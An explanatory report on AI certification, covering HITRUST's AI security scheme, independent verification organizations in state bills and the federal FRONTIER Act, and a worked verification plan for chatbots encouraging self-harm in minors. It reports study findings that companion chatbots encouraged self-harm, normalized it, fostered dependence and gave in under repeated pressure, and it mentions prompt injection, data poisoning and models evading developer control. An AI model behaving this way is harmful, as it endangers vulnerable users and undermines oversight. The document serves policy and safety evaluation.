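# Risk-Specific and General-Purpose AI Certification

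## What an AI certificate covers

An AI certificate is a formal statement by an independent body that an AI system or the organization behind it has met a set of requirements. Companies use certificates to reassure customers, insurers and regulators, and a few American laws and bills now give them some weight in court. Certificates vary widely in scope. A verifier might certify only that a companion chatbot does not encourage self-harm in minors, or it might certify more broadly that the chatbot is safe or that its maker governs AI responsibly.

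Certification against one or a few harms that the certificate names is *risk-specific*. Certification of overall safety or governance, with no closed list of harms, is *general-purpose*. (General-purpose certification has nothing to do with "general-purpose AI models", the industry's term for systems like the ones behind ChatGPT. A verifier could certify such a model in either way.)

### Who takes part

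For a companion chatbot, a *developer* trains the underlying model, and a *deployer* builds it into a product and offers it to users. These are often different companies, so the evidence is split between them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer has the training records and test results, while information about real use is available to the deployer, but often nobody collects it.

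The *verifier* examines the evidence and issues the certificate. A private verifier that a government has licensed, approved or designated to do this work is an *independent verification organization*, or IVO. The *government* sets the terms of the license and can revoke it. Ordinary commercial certifiers usually answer to an accreditation body instead, such as the Standards Council of Canada. The people who *rely* on the certificate include parents, hospital purchasing departments, insurers and perhaps judges. They rarely see the tests, so nearly everything they know about the system's safety comes from the wording of the certificate.

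### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between *hazard*, *harm* and *risk*. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm in its entry for *hazard* (2013). The harm is the injury itself. Electropedia's entry for *risk* (2013) combines the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm. So the chatbot's tendency to produce encouraging messages about self-harm is a hazard, a teenager's injury is a harm, and the risk depends on how often the messages lead to injury and how bad the injury is. Because risk rarely falls to zero, a verifier who certifies against a risk has to decide how much of it may remain, which is the *acceptable level of risk*.

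The first edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for people who draft safety standards, recommends "protective helmet" over "safety helmet" because readers tend to take "safety" as a guarantee that no harm will come. "Protective" describes what the helmet is for, and the same advice applies to the wording of certificates. That edition also limits harm to physical injury and damage to health or property, so a discriminatory hiring tool would do no harm under its definition. Two verifiers who define harm differently can therefore both certify a system as free of unacceptable risk and mean different things.

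### Testing, audit, verification and certification

*Testing* produces a measurement. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, describe a Chinese standard for generative AI under which developers keep at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not. Putting a sample of those questions to the model and counting refusals is a test. *Verification* uses evidence to check whether a stated claim is true. In the Chinese case the claim would be that the model refuses at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second. An *audit* examines an organization's records and conduct: whether the company really maintained the questions, ran the test and acted on failures. (People use the word loosely, and some laws call any outside assessment an audit.)

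*Certification* is the formal statement at the end. In the international vocabulary quoted in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, the word applies only to a statement by a third party. A company's statement about itself is called a "declaration". According to the same entry, such a statement does not by itself provide any contractual or legal guarantee. A certificate protects a company in court only if a statute or contract provides that protection.

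### The four dimensions of scope

A certificate's *scope* is the system, harms, setting and period it covers. Much of the confusion about "narrow" and "broad" certificates comes from treating these four dimensions as one.

The *system* might be a single version of a model, a product built on it, or only the way an organization runs its processes. Certificates of the last kind, such as those for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, are called management-system certificates. A well-run company can earn one and still release a bad chatbot. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) warns that people often mistake these certificates for product certificates.

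The *harms* covered can range from one named injury to anything that might go wrong. The *setting* includes the system's users, uses and surroundings. Kalkar and colleagues describe a model that screens job applicants in one place and drafts emails in another, and suggest that only the screening may warrant independent verification. They argue that a finding should not carry over automatically to a new workflow, population or jurisdiction, because a system's risks change with its surroundings. The *period* is how long the certificate lasts. By their reasoning, an update to the model should trigger a review even if the certificate has not expired.

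A certificate can be narrow on one dimension and broad on another. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 concern only catastrophic risks, but they cover the largest developers' models regardless of use. A verifier could instead examine one version of one hospital's chatbot for every harm the hospital's staff can think of.

### HITRUST's AI security certification

The clearest commercial example of a certificate that covers a narrow range of harms comes from HITRUST (2024), a Texas organization that certifies information security. Its AI security certification, launched in November 2024, addresses the thirteen threats listed in HITRUST's *AI Security Threats*. They include prompt injection (hiding instructions in a model's input), data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) and model theft. A few can occur without an attacker, such as confabulation, where a language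 model makes things up.

HITRUST drew up the list by comparing 22 published guides and catalogues and favoring threats that many of them discussed heavily. It dropped threats that did not concern the security of deployed systems, and it said that it was not aiming for complete coverage. More recently, HITRUST's *AI Trust Requires More Than AI Ambition* reported that its requirements cover over 97% of adversarial techniques, based on a review of 4,761 threat articles and nearly 400,000 indicators. HITRUST calculated this figure itself, and it does not measure coverage of harms outside security.

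HITRUST's specification is unusually clear about what it excludes: fairness, privacy matters such as consent to the use of data, and AI safety, which it describes as ensuring that the system does not harm individuals. So a companion chatbot could meet the certificate's requirements and still encourage a teenager to self-harm.

Only organizations that deploy AI systems can obtain HITRUST's certificate. A software vendor that sends customer reviews to OpenAI's GPT-4o through its own product qualifies, even though it trained no model. A job board whose staff paste résumés into a chatbot by hand does not qualify, because it has an AI-enabled process but no AI-enabled system of its own. The assessment covers the application and the platform that serves the model, but not how a company's employees use AI. HITRUST accepts almost any kind of model, from a linear regression to a large language model,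 and its *Robust AI System Security Assurance* opens the scheme to providers in all industries.

A rule-based system must meet 27 requirements and a generative one 41. The total can reach 44 if the data or model is confidential. For 25 of the 44, a company can reuse at least part of a certified supplier's result. The certificate lasts one or two years when a company attaches it to one of HITRUST's ordinary security assessments. HITRUST at first offered it only this way, arguing that AI security means little without security in the underlying software and data centers. It now also offers the certificate on its own.

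The requirements are mostly controls, such as limiting how fast users can query the model, filtering its inputs, restricting who can change it, and running exercises in which testers attack it. A verifier can check each of these more easily than whether a company is "responsible". But checking that defenses are in place and working is weaker than measuring how often attacks succeed. HITRUST markets its certificate by contrasting it with ISO/IEC 42001, saying that governance shows intent while HITRUST proves security in practice, but "proves" is too strong a word for a list of controls. Defining the harm narrowly makes an outcome measurable in principle, but someone still has to measure it.

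### From regulatory markets to IVOs

HITRUST chose its own thirteen threats. The idea behind IVOs is that a public authority should decide what private verifiers have to achieve.

Governments have long relied on private inspectors. McAllister, in *Regulation by Third-Party Verification*, describes schemes in which regulated companies must hire independent auditors to verify their data and determine whether they comply. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic went further in a 2020 preprint, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, and in the longer article that grew out of it. They argue that governments lack the skill to turn a public demand such as "make AI safe" into technical requirements and cannot keep pace with the technology. They also argue that industry has the skill but no democratic mandate to decide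 which risks the public should bear.

Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government sets an outcome, either as a number, such as an accident rate, or as a principle. Private regulators devise their own methods for reaching it and apply for licenses. Companies that build or use AI must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but may choose among several and switch. The government keeps measuring results, and suspends or revokes the license of a regulator that falls short. Because every licensee has to reach the same outcome, the regulators are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency rather than leniency. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that this depends on the government being able to measure the outcome well.

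Their most detailed example is risk-specific. A government wants to reduce the chance that someone misuses a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day) to make biological weapons, so it licenses companies that attack models to find weaknesses. The standard starts as a principle that the testing must warrant "high confidence" that state-of-the-art attacks cannot get the model to help non-state actors produce certain listed toxins. A group of experts judges what counts as high confidence, and more exact metrics may come later. The authors could not set the pass mark in advance, even for a single harm, a single kind of misuse and a list of toxins.

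The American nonprofit Fathom turned the idea into a legislative proposal. Hadfield has been a senior adviser there since 2025, according to her curriculum vitae (Hadfield, 2026), so the theory and the campaign are not independent. In an early version, Fathom proposed that a state attorney general license "multi-stakeholder regulatory organizations". AI companies could volunteer for certification against best practices for preventing personal injury and property damage. In return, they would gain a defense against lawsuits over such harms, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. This was close to general-purpose certification because it covered any physical injury in any setting.

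In *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman describe the later version, which divides the task. A government defines outcomes on matters such as biological risk, child safety and self-harm, and several IVOs compete "per claim". Each applicant submits a *verification plan* that sets out what it will check and how, and must show that its methods are *adequate*, meaning that they would keep the risk at the acceptable level. Fathom's *Behind the Scenes of an Independent Verification Organization (IVO)* reports that when Fathom rehearsed the process with the technical team at Transluce, the participants worked through two specific harms, vulnerable computer code and material encouraging self-harm.

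### The case for each kind of claim

Suppose, using an invented figure, that a verifier certifies that version 4 of a chatbot, used by people under 18, encourages self-harm in fewer than one in 10,000 test conversations that raise the subject. Another team can rerun the test and find that the claim is false. A regulator can compare two verifiers who make the same claim and ask whether either employs anyone who understands adolescent self-harm. Now suppose the certificate reads "safe and responsibly governed", and a user is hurt the next day. The company can answer, perhaps correctly, that its processes were sound and that no process prevents everything. Hardly any event would show this certificate to be wrong, so it gives a parent very little information. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's report, to which Hadfield contributed, similarly argues that unless someone states consistently what certification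 is for, assessors do not know what to look for and buyers cannot compare certificates.

The argument for general-purpose certification is that the same teenager can come to harm in ways the narrow certificate doesn't cover. The chatbot might give dangerous dieting advice or leak private conversations. The list of harms is written before people use the product, and its writers may have chosen them for reasons that have little to do with where most of the damage occurs. Hadfield and Clark themselves warn against attending only to "a handful of politically salient risks". Kalkar and colleagues object that current designs for IVOs concentrate on catastrophe at the expense of harms that are already common. With a new technology, the worst harm may also be one that nobody has listed. Unlike a fixed list, a requirement to look for new hazards, record incidents and correct them can address such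 a harm. The Schwartz Reisman Institute says structured risk assessment under IEC 61508, an older standard for safety-critical electronics, has coped even with "unknown unknowns", though it cites experience, not figures.

A certificate could cover many named harms at once, but this would require more tests and still leave out any harm not on the list. It therefore matters a good deal who writes the list. Hadfield and Freedman give that job to the government, and Kalkar and colleagues likewise hold that verifiers should not decide which risks deserve regulation. Ohio's bill, as they summarize it, would let each verifier choose the risks it assesses.

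## How laws and bills define what a verifier may certify

California enacted a law on independent verification organizations in September 2026, and legislators in Ohio, Virginia, Connecticut and Congress have drafted bills on them. The texts differ on who names the risks a verifier may certify against and on what the government approves when it admits a verifier. Under the Ohio and Virginia bills, the applicant would name the risks and the state would approve a plan for each. California's law lists no risks, and a state agency approves only the organization. One bill in Congress itself defines a single class of risk and would limit verifiers to it.

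### Ohio and Virginia: a plan for each named risk

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, as introduced, would let the state attorney general license IVOs. Each applicant would file a plan listing "the risk or risks" it intends to verify and proposing, for each one, a definition of acceptable mitigation and a way to measure it. The attorney general could grant a license after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that its plan is adequate. Participation would be voluntary for developers and deployers.

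Under Ohio's bill, an applicant whose plan is adequate for only some of its proposed risks gets a license for those risks only. The license must "expressly and specifically identify" them, along with any market segment, such as companion chatbots, to which the applicant has asked to be limited. Suppose an applicant wants to check companion chatbots for encouragement of self-harm, dangerous dieting advice and wrong advice about medicines. The attorney general finds the self-harm tests convincing but sees no reliable measurements behind the other two. The applicant could then certify chatbots for the self-harm risk, but a certificate about their dieting advice would fall outside its license and have no effect under the bill's liability provisions.

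Without partial licensing, one weak part could cause an otherwise good application to fail. Applicants would have a reason to leave out any harm that is difficult to measure, and a regulator who badly wanted a self-harm verifier might be tempted to approve the weak parts too. Partial licensing removes both problems but makes more work for the attorney general's office, which has to judge each risk separately and may receive long lists of risks from applicants who lose little if some are rejected.

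The attorney general must state the licensed risks in the license, but the bill has no rule on how a certificate must present them to the public. A parent might see "verified by an Ohio-licensed organization" on a chatbot's sign-up page and never learn that the license covers only self-harm.

The bill also limits the applicant's choice by defining an IVO as a body that assesses adherence to best practices for preventing personal injury and property damage. A verifier would be unlikely to get a license to check a hiring tool for discrimination, or a chatbot for leaks of private conversations, unless it could tie those harms to personal injury or property damage.

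The bill never defines "risk", so within that boundary it leaves open how broad a single risk may be. An applicant could try to list "personal injury from using a chatbot" as one risk, which would in effect be general-purpose certification. The requirement for measurable outcomes would make such a plan hard to write, and the attorney general could reject the risk as not specific enough. But these are matters of judgment, and one attorney general might accept "mental health harm to minors" where another would insist on "encouragement of self-harm".

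The attorney general could refuse a risk that an applicant proposed to cover, but apparently could not order anyone to cover one. The bill lets the office add required elements to the plan by rule but does not mention adding risks. If nobody applied to verify dieting advice, no licensed verifier would check it. However, licensed verifiers would have to include anonymized descriptions of risks beyond their licenses in their annual reports, and comment on whether existing safeguards against them are adequate. Through these reports, the legislature would learn about some of the harms that no verifier had chosen to cover.

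A committee draft of the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026), dated January 28, closely follows the same design. The applicant names the risks, the state may license it for only some of them, and the license must specify both risks and market segments. The bill uses a different regulator, the Virginia Information Technologies Agency, which would issue licenses after consulting the attorney general's consumer protection staff and an advisory council on the program.

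Virginia's draft also relies more than Ohio's bill on the applicant's own metrics. The agency must find that verified systems will mitigate one or more risks to an acceptable level, "including as defined by the metrics the applicant proposes". Applicants in Ohio also propose metrics, but the bill's test for a license does not refer to them in this way. An agency that took Virginia's wording literally might check only whether a plan would meet its own targets. It should also check whether those targets are strict enough, and the word "acceptable" leaves it room to do so.

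### Connecticut: five places in a pilot

Connecticut legislators first put a verification pilot into SB 5, an AI bill, and then replaced it with a section of HB 5222, a broad consumer-protection bill. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) describes the replacement as "substantially similar", but the SB 5 pilot was meant to ensure compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, while the HB 5222 pilot concerns best practices for preventing "personal injury, property damage, data privacy harms, and other harms". A chatbot can harm its users even if the company selling it complies with every AI law in the state, so this change makes the pilot more useful to them.

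Because Connecticut's pilot includes "other harms," it also lacks the outer limit on harms in the Ohio and Virginia bills. An applicant in Connecticut could propose to verify a hiring tool against discrimination. But the pilot covers AI models, while the Ohio and Virginia bills cover both models and the applications that companies build on them. A companion chatbot is an application, and much of its behavior comes from instructions and filters the deployer adds to the model. Verifiers in the pilot would have to reassess a model when its deployment context or intended use changes materially, so they would still consider the application to some extent.

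Applicants describe the harms they want to prevent and, for each risk, propose an acceptable level and a way to measure it. Connecticut's consumer protection commissioner may then approve up to five applicants. The state's Office of Legislative Research lists no requirement that the commissioner first determine whether a plan is adequate, and no rule for approving part of an application. Each approval has a definite scope, because a company may use its verification in a private lawsuit only if the case concerns a harm or risk within that scope.

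The limit of five lets the commissioner influence which harms the pilot covers in a way that Ohio's attorney general could not. If twelve organizations apply and four of the best plans concern self-harm, the commissioner can approve all four and learn which methods work, or approve one and leave room for other harms. The commissioner can make this choice without having to publish a list of priorities.

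Connecticut's pilot runs from October 1, 2027 to March 31, 2031. The consumer protection department must evaluate it by December 31, 2028, fifteen months after the start, which leaves little time to approve verifiers, verify models and see whether people are safer. The department must also survey similar laws elsewhere and, if advantageous, recommend how Connecticut and other states could recognize each other's verifiers. An Ohio license would make this fairly easy because, unlike a California designation, it would list the risks that the state had examined.

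### California: from a list of risks to approval of the verifier

The 2025 version of California's SB 813 listed high-impact risks that every verifier's plan had to address. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a page on a legislation-tracking site, shows the text that the governor approved on September 9, 2026 below a summary of an older version. In the older version, a new AI Standards and Safety Commission would have designated IVOs to carry out plans for mitigating risks. The enacted law has no commission, no required list of risks and no plan for each risk.

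The law instead gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to work out how to designate IVOs. An applicant must show its qualifications and describe the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider, at a minimum, whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks and identify suitable metrics, has people with enough technical expertise, and is independent of the companies it assesses. It must also consider how the applicant manages conflicts of interest. Companies may pay their verifier at market rates, as long as payment does not depend on the result.

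These criteria cover an examiner's competence and honesty but do not settle what it will examine. Under the GovBuddy text, the agency never has to decide how many bad chatbot answers are acceptable, or even whether a verifier should look for self-harm. A designated organization could issue a certificate limited to self-harm in minors or one stating that the developer is responsibly governed, and its designation would be equally valid in either case.

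The definitions make the scope harder to determine. An IVO is an "AI auditor" that the agency has designated. An AI auditor is someone who conducts a "covered" audit, which assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. This suggests that whichever other statute the company must obey would define the harms. But under a later provision, an IVO need not audit compliance with state law to register. The agency will presumably have to explain in its criteria what else designated verifiers may do.

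California's approach has practical advantages. The agency can borrow from existing standards for auditors, as the law directs it to do where practicable. When a new harm appears, verifiers can start testing for it without asking permission, whereas an Ohio verifier would first need a license for the new risk. Officials also don't have to approve thousands of technical details that they may not understand.

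However, California's agency will examine the applicant's methods without setting the outcome that Hadfield and Clark's proposal depends on. A firm with excellent cybersecurity engineers could qualify and then certify chatbots used by depressed teenagers, unless the agency ties "sufficient technical expertise" to particular subjects. The agency may do so because the statute's criteria are only a minimum. Working groups of safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise it on the criteria. Until the agency makes that change, a parent can infer from a designation that the verifier is probably competent and independent in general, but not which harms it checked. The agency must also publish a notice that its requirements and criteria do not amount to a state endorsement of any AI system.

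### The FRONTIER Act: one class of risk, fixed in the statute

In July 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill specifies which risk a verifier must assess, rather than leaving the choice to applicants or regulators. It would require the largest AI developers to hire a verifier licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The verifier would assess whether the developer adequately mitigates *catastrophic risk*, which the bill defines in two steps.

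The definition covers only harm in which a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The incident must also involve a frontier model doing one of three things: providing help that is not publicly available in making a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that is already available elsewhere in a substantially similar form, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

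A companion chatbot that encouraged a hundred teenagers to hurt themselves over a year would almost certainly fall outside this definition, because the injuries would come from separate incidents and encouraging self-harm is not one of the listed behaviors the model must be engaged in. Even a very large total of individual injuries would not meet the threshold.

The named harms are narrow, but much of the evidence assessed concerns how the developer runs itself. The assessment covers the developer's written safety framework, its governance, its monitoring of risks and its mitigation of any it detects, and it includes models used only internally. A separate provision requires large developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they have followed their own frameworks, while the licensed verifier has the harder job of deciding whether those frameworks are good enough.

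The FRONTIER Act also defines "acceptable" mitigation, whereas Ohio and Virginia would leave each applicant to propose a definition. Mitigation is acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both, so a very useful model may carry more risk than a less useful one. A verification team hired for its knowledge of biological weapons would therefore have to judge the value of a model's contributions to medicine or software, and two competent teams could disagree widely about that.

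The federal bill does not offer a partial license like Ohio's. An applicant with expertise in biological weapons but not in models that evade control could not get a license for biology alone. It could work as a subcontractor to a licensed verifier, which would remain responsible for the whole assessment. The Under Secretary would also set procedures for forming expert panels on specific catastrophic risks to advise on granting and revoking licenses.

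Only a few companies would have to hire a licensed verifier. The duty would apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $5 billion in revenue over the previous 36 months and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the same period. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the requirement to a smaller company that trained a dangerous model more efficiently. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) calls the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority "narrow".

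The July bill grew out of a June proposal. According to an FAQ also from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the June draft would have written the leading state laws on frontier safety into national law. These include Illinois's SB 315, whose audits of the largest developers also cover only catastrophic risk. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the July bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on July 23. BillTrack50 summarizes it as overriding state laws that impose new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, while leaving states their powers over consumer protection and the protection of minors. The bill would probably have overridden Illinois's mandatory audits but not Ohio's voluntary licenses, which impose no duty on developers.

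Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as one of three serious proposals on frontier AI before Congress as of December 4, 2026, none of which would override stronger state laws. Obernolte was not formally a sponsor of the revised version, although Trahan said they were still talking. The revised bill still relies on independent verifiers, as does Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies, so it would not need to define what a private body may certify.

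Developers may have auditors before Congress settles any of this. Hashim and colleagues also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

| Text | Who names the risks | What the government approves | Approval for one harm alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio HB 628, as introduced | The applicant, within personal injury and property damage | The verifier's independence and its plan for each risk | Yes |
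| Virginia SB 384, January 2026 draft | The applicant, within personal injury and property damage | The verifier's independence and its plan for each risk | Yes |
| Connecticut HB 5222 pilot, as amended in the House | The applicant, for harms of any kind | Up to five verifiers, each with a stated scope | Yes |
| California SB 813, as signed | Nobody | The verifier's competence, methods and independence | Approval is not tied to harms |
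| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The legislators, as one class | The verifier's independence and its plan for the whole class | No |

### Who should choose the risks

Kalkar and colleagues complain that a focus on catastrophe crowds out common harms. Their complaint fits the FRONTIER Act and Illinois's law, but it fits the other state texts less well. Ohio's bill does not steer applicants toward certification for biological weapons risks, and its liability provisions probably steer them away from it, because companies will pay for certificates against the injuries they expect to be sued over. A family is more likely to sue over a chatbot's conversations with a teenager than over a hypothetical pandemic.

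The same reasoning is one of the better arguments for putting catastrophic risk first in a statute. If applicants choose which risks to cover, few verifiers may choose catastrophic ones, because no customer bears much of the expected loss. An injured user can at least bring a claim, however unsatisfactory, but a developer that contributed to thousands of deaths could not compensate everyone through ordinary lawsuits. Legislators who want someone to check for catastrophic risk probably have to require it by name.

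In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argue that the summer's incidents involving multiple AI agents, together with whistleblower accounts, show that the most advanced systems pose substantial catastrophic risks and plausibly existential ones. They call for mandatory independent audits and binding government safety standards "for advanced AI". Although the signatories include consumer advocates such as Common Sense Media and Consumer Reports, the letter leaves further safety requirements for children's chatbots out of its minimum demands and lists them among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention". Kalkar and colleagues object to this order of priority.

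The letter also distinguishes the power to name a risk from the power to decide how much protection is enough. A legislature can name the risk and leave the second decision to companies or verifiers, but that would not satisfy the coalition. Fathom, which is not a neutral party, praises the July version of the FRONTIER Act for setting "one public standard", the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and letting licensed verifiers compete over methods. But a standard that compares a model's benefits with its dangers leaves much to the judgment of whoever compares them. Hashim and colleagues describe the revised bill as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

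The strongest practical argument for a single federal choice is that companies and verifiers would otherwise face different rules in each state. Representative Scott Peters, another sponsor of the July bill, contrasts its uniform standards with a "fifty-state patchwork" in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The differences matter to AI companies mainly where verification is compulsory, since a developer that dislikes Ohio's voluntary scheme can stay out of it. They would affect verifiers sooner. To offer the same set of tests in three states, an organization that tests chatbots for encouragement of self-harm might have to persuade Ohio's attorney general that its plan for that risk is adequate, compete for one of five places in Connecticut, and prove its general competence in California.

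But a federal standard for catastrophic risk would not unify any of that work. The July bill left consumer protection and the protection of minors to the states, which makes sense only if the states address everyday harms. So far, state laws and bills mostly invite private organizations to volunteer. Even if Congress adopted the FRONTIER Act in full, parents would still have no assurance that anyone had tested whether a chatbot encourages self-harm.

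Letting verifiers choose which harms to cover has benefits, since they may notice a new harm years before a legislature does and they know which harms they can measure. But they will also favor the harms that are cheap to test for and that paying clients want covered. Kalkar and colleagues' objection to letting verifiers choose seems strongest where a certificate affects an injured person's chances in court, because that person had no part in choosing the verifier or its list of harms.

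The Ohio and Virginia bills let each applicant propose its own acceptable level of protection, so they lack the common outcome that is supposed to keep Hadfield and Clark's regulators from competing on leniency. One verifier might permit a chatbot to encourage self-harm in one of every 10,000 test conversations and another in one of every 1,000 (both figures are invented). If the regulator licensed both, companies with weaker chatbots would hire the more lenient one. The regulator could prevent this by consistently refusing looser plans, and its licensing decisions would then gradually set a public standard.

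A government could publish that standard at the start. It could list the harms it most wants checked, including common ones such as self-harm among minors, set a minimum level of protection for each, and license verifiers harm by harm, as Ohio would. Applicants could propose new harms for the list. This would resemble the system Hadfield and Freedman describe. None of the five texts in the table combines a public list of everyday harms with partial licensing. The 2025 version of California's bill had a list of high-impact risks, and Ohio and Virginia have partial licensing without a list.

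## Building a verification plan for one named harm

A verifier that wants a license in Ohio or a place in Connecticut's pilot has to give the regulator a procedure for assessing a harm. The Ohio General Assembly's bill and the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's analysis of HB 5222 both list the harm, its acceptable level, metrics, targets, data sources, a test and reporting protocol, standards for the companies that seek verification, and arrangements for monitoring and correction. Neither lists an explanation of how the system could cause the harm, but a verifier needs to work that out to choose sensible tests.

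For a companion chatbot that might encourage self-harm in a minor, the verifier might propose a limit of 1 harmful reply per 1,000 conversations in which a minor discloses self-harm. This figure is only an illustration, and much of the work is in defining terms such as "harmful reply" and "discloses."

Naming one harm makes a chatbot easier to test. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that evaluation works for task-specific AI, such as a credit-scoring model, because evaluators know what the system is supposed to do, can bound the situations it will face and can repeat each other's results. A chatbot built on a general-purpose model has no single task to measure it against. A named harm gives evaluators something specific to test for, but they still can't bound the situations the chatbot will face, because a teenager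 using it can type anything.

### Naming the harm

A chatbot that helps a 15-year-old hide injuries from a parent has clearly done something harmful, but one that sympathizes warmly and never asks whether the teenager is hurt is harder to classify.

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts these in separate categories. It tested 18 chatbots in simulated conversations with teenagers aged 13 to 17, using 22 criteria that clinicians helped to develop. One criterion forbids encouraging self-harm or helping someone do it or hide it. Another requires the chatbot to check for suicidal intent and injury after recent self-harm. Chatbots failed to respond properly to self-harm in close to 75% of the cases where it came up. If the verifier counts such omissions as harmful replies, a limit of 1 per 1,000 would probably rule out all 18 chatbots. If only encouragement and practical help count,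 the limit is much easier to meet, but a chatbot could meet it while ignoring an injury. The example plan uses the narrower definition because the certificate is about encouragement, and it reports omissions separately.

The plan also needs to define "discloses." The simulated teenagers in SAFE-Teen sometimes stated a fact plainly, but at other times they shared part of it, hinted at it or denied it. A plan that counts only plain statements leaves out the conversations in which a chatbot is most likely to miss the problem. The verifier also shouldn't use the app's own detector to decide which conversations contain a disclosure, because the count would then omit every disclosure the detector missed.

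Even with careful wording, experts may disagree about individual replies. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists use a shared rubric to rate 360 AI responses to mental-health messages. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and researchers usually treat 0.40 as the minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists had different clinical philosophies: one put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third gave more weight to culture. Hiring more raters would not resolve these differences.

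The psychiatrists, however, were rating eight factors on a five-point scale. A yes-or-no question such as "did this reply help the user hide an injury?" leaves raters less room to disagree over philosophy. The clinicians who worked on SAFE-Teen likewise found that a middle rating of "partly met" made scoring harder. *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications* (Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that many of the properties people want to certify lack a precise definition or common metrics. For self-harm, the verifier can make the definition more precise by attaching borderline replies to the plan, with a ruling and a reason for each. Some disagreement will remain, so the plan should state whose judgment prevails.

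### Tracing how the chatbot could cause it

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful list of routes to harm. The researchers, working mainly at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, ran 960 conversations between simulated users in suicidal crisis and real products, and looked for nine harmful behaviors. Some contribute directly to an injury: giving methods, moving the user toward action, and making self-harm seem normal or glorious. Others work more slowly, such as confirming a user's hopeless beliefs, inducing shame, or taking the place of friends and professional care. The chatbot can also minimize or deny the danger.

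The product matters as well as the model. Liao and colleagues found at least five instances of harmful behavior in 77% to 93% of conversations with Replika and three Character.AI characters, but in 17% with GPT-5.5 and 10% with Claude Sonnet 5. The three characters, a "Best Friend", a "Bully Cheerleader" and a "Therapist", all used the same default model, and the therapist had the highest rate. Because they tested the apps from outside, they could not determine whether the harmful behavior came from training, hidden instructions or product design. A verifier with the developer's cooperation could test the bare model first, then add the instructions, character, memory and filters one at a time to see where the harmful replies begin.

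Some failures appear only after a user persists. In one SAFE-Teen conversation, a simulated 14-year-old who had talked to GPT-5.6 Luna every night for ten months asked it to say "I love you". The chatbot declined several times, then agreed to say it as pretense, and eventually said it outright. Across the 18 chatbots, the failure rate on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points when the simulated teenager turned down outside help. A dependent teenager who avoids other people is plausibly at greater risk of self-harm, but the verifier would need separate evidence for that.

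A verification plan that gives credit for detection alone would not show whether a chatbot responds safely, because chatbots often recognize a risk and still behave harmfully. Grok 4.3 recognized the risk in 85% of Liao and colleagues' conversations but showed five or more instances of harmful behavior in 82.5%. Mock and colleagues found a similar pattern in the reasoning text that nine of their chatbots produced before replying. Replies failed 66% of the time when the chatbot missed the risk in its reasoning, 58% when it noted the risk but did not plan everything the situation called for, and 14% when it planned every required step. The cases where a chatbot planned well may also have been easier.

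### Setting the acceptable level

If minors disclose self-harm to the app in 200,000 conversations a year (another invented figure), a limit of 1 per 1,000 permits 200 harmful replies a year. No clinical study can establish that 200 is acceptable and 300 is not. The verifier could defend the limit by comparing it with a benchmark, such as the error rate of trained crisis volunteers or of the safest chatbot available, but choosing the benchmark is also a judgment.

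Connecticut requires applicants to give some justification for the level they chose, by proposing metrics that can show whether it "produces beneficial outcomes". Showing that the chatbot stayed under the limit would not be enough. Ohio asks for metrics that are reasonable proxies for reaching the acceptable level, and more or less takes the level itself as given.

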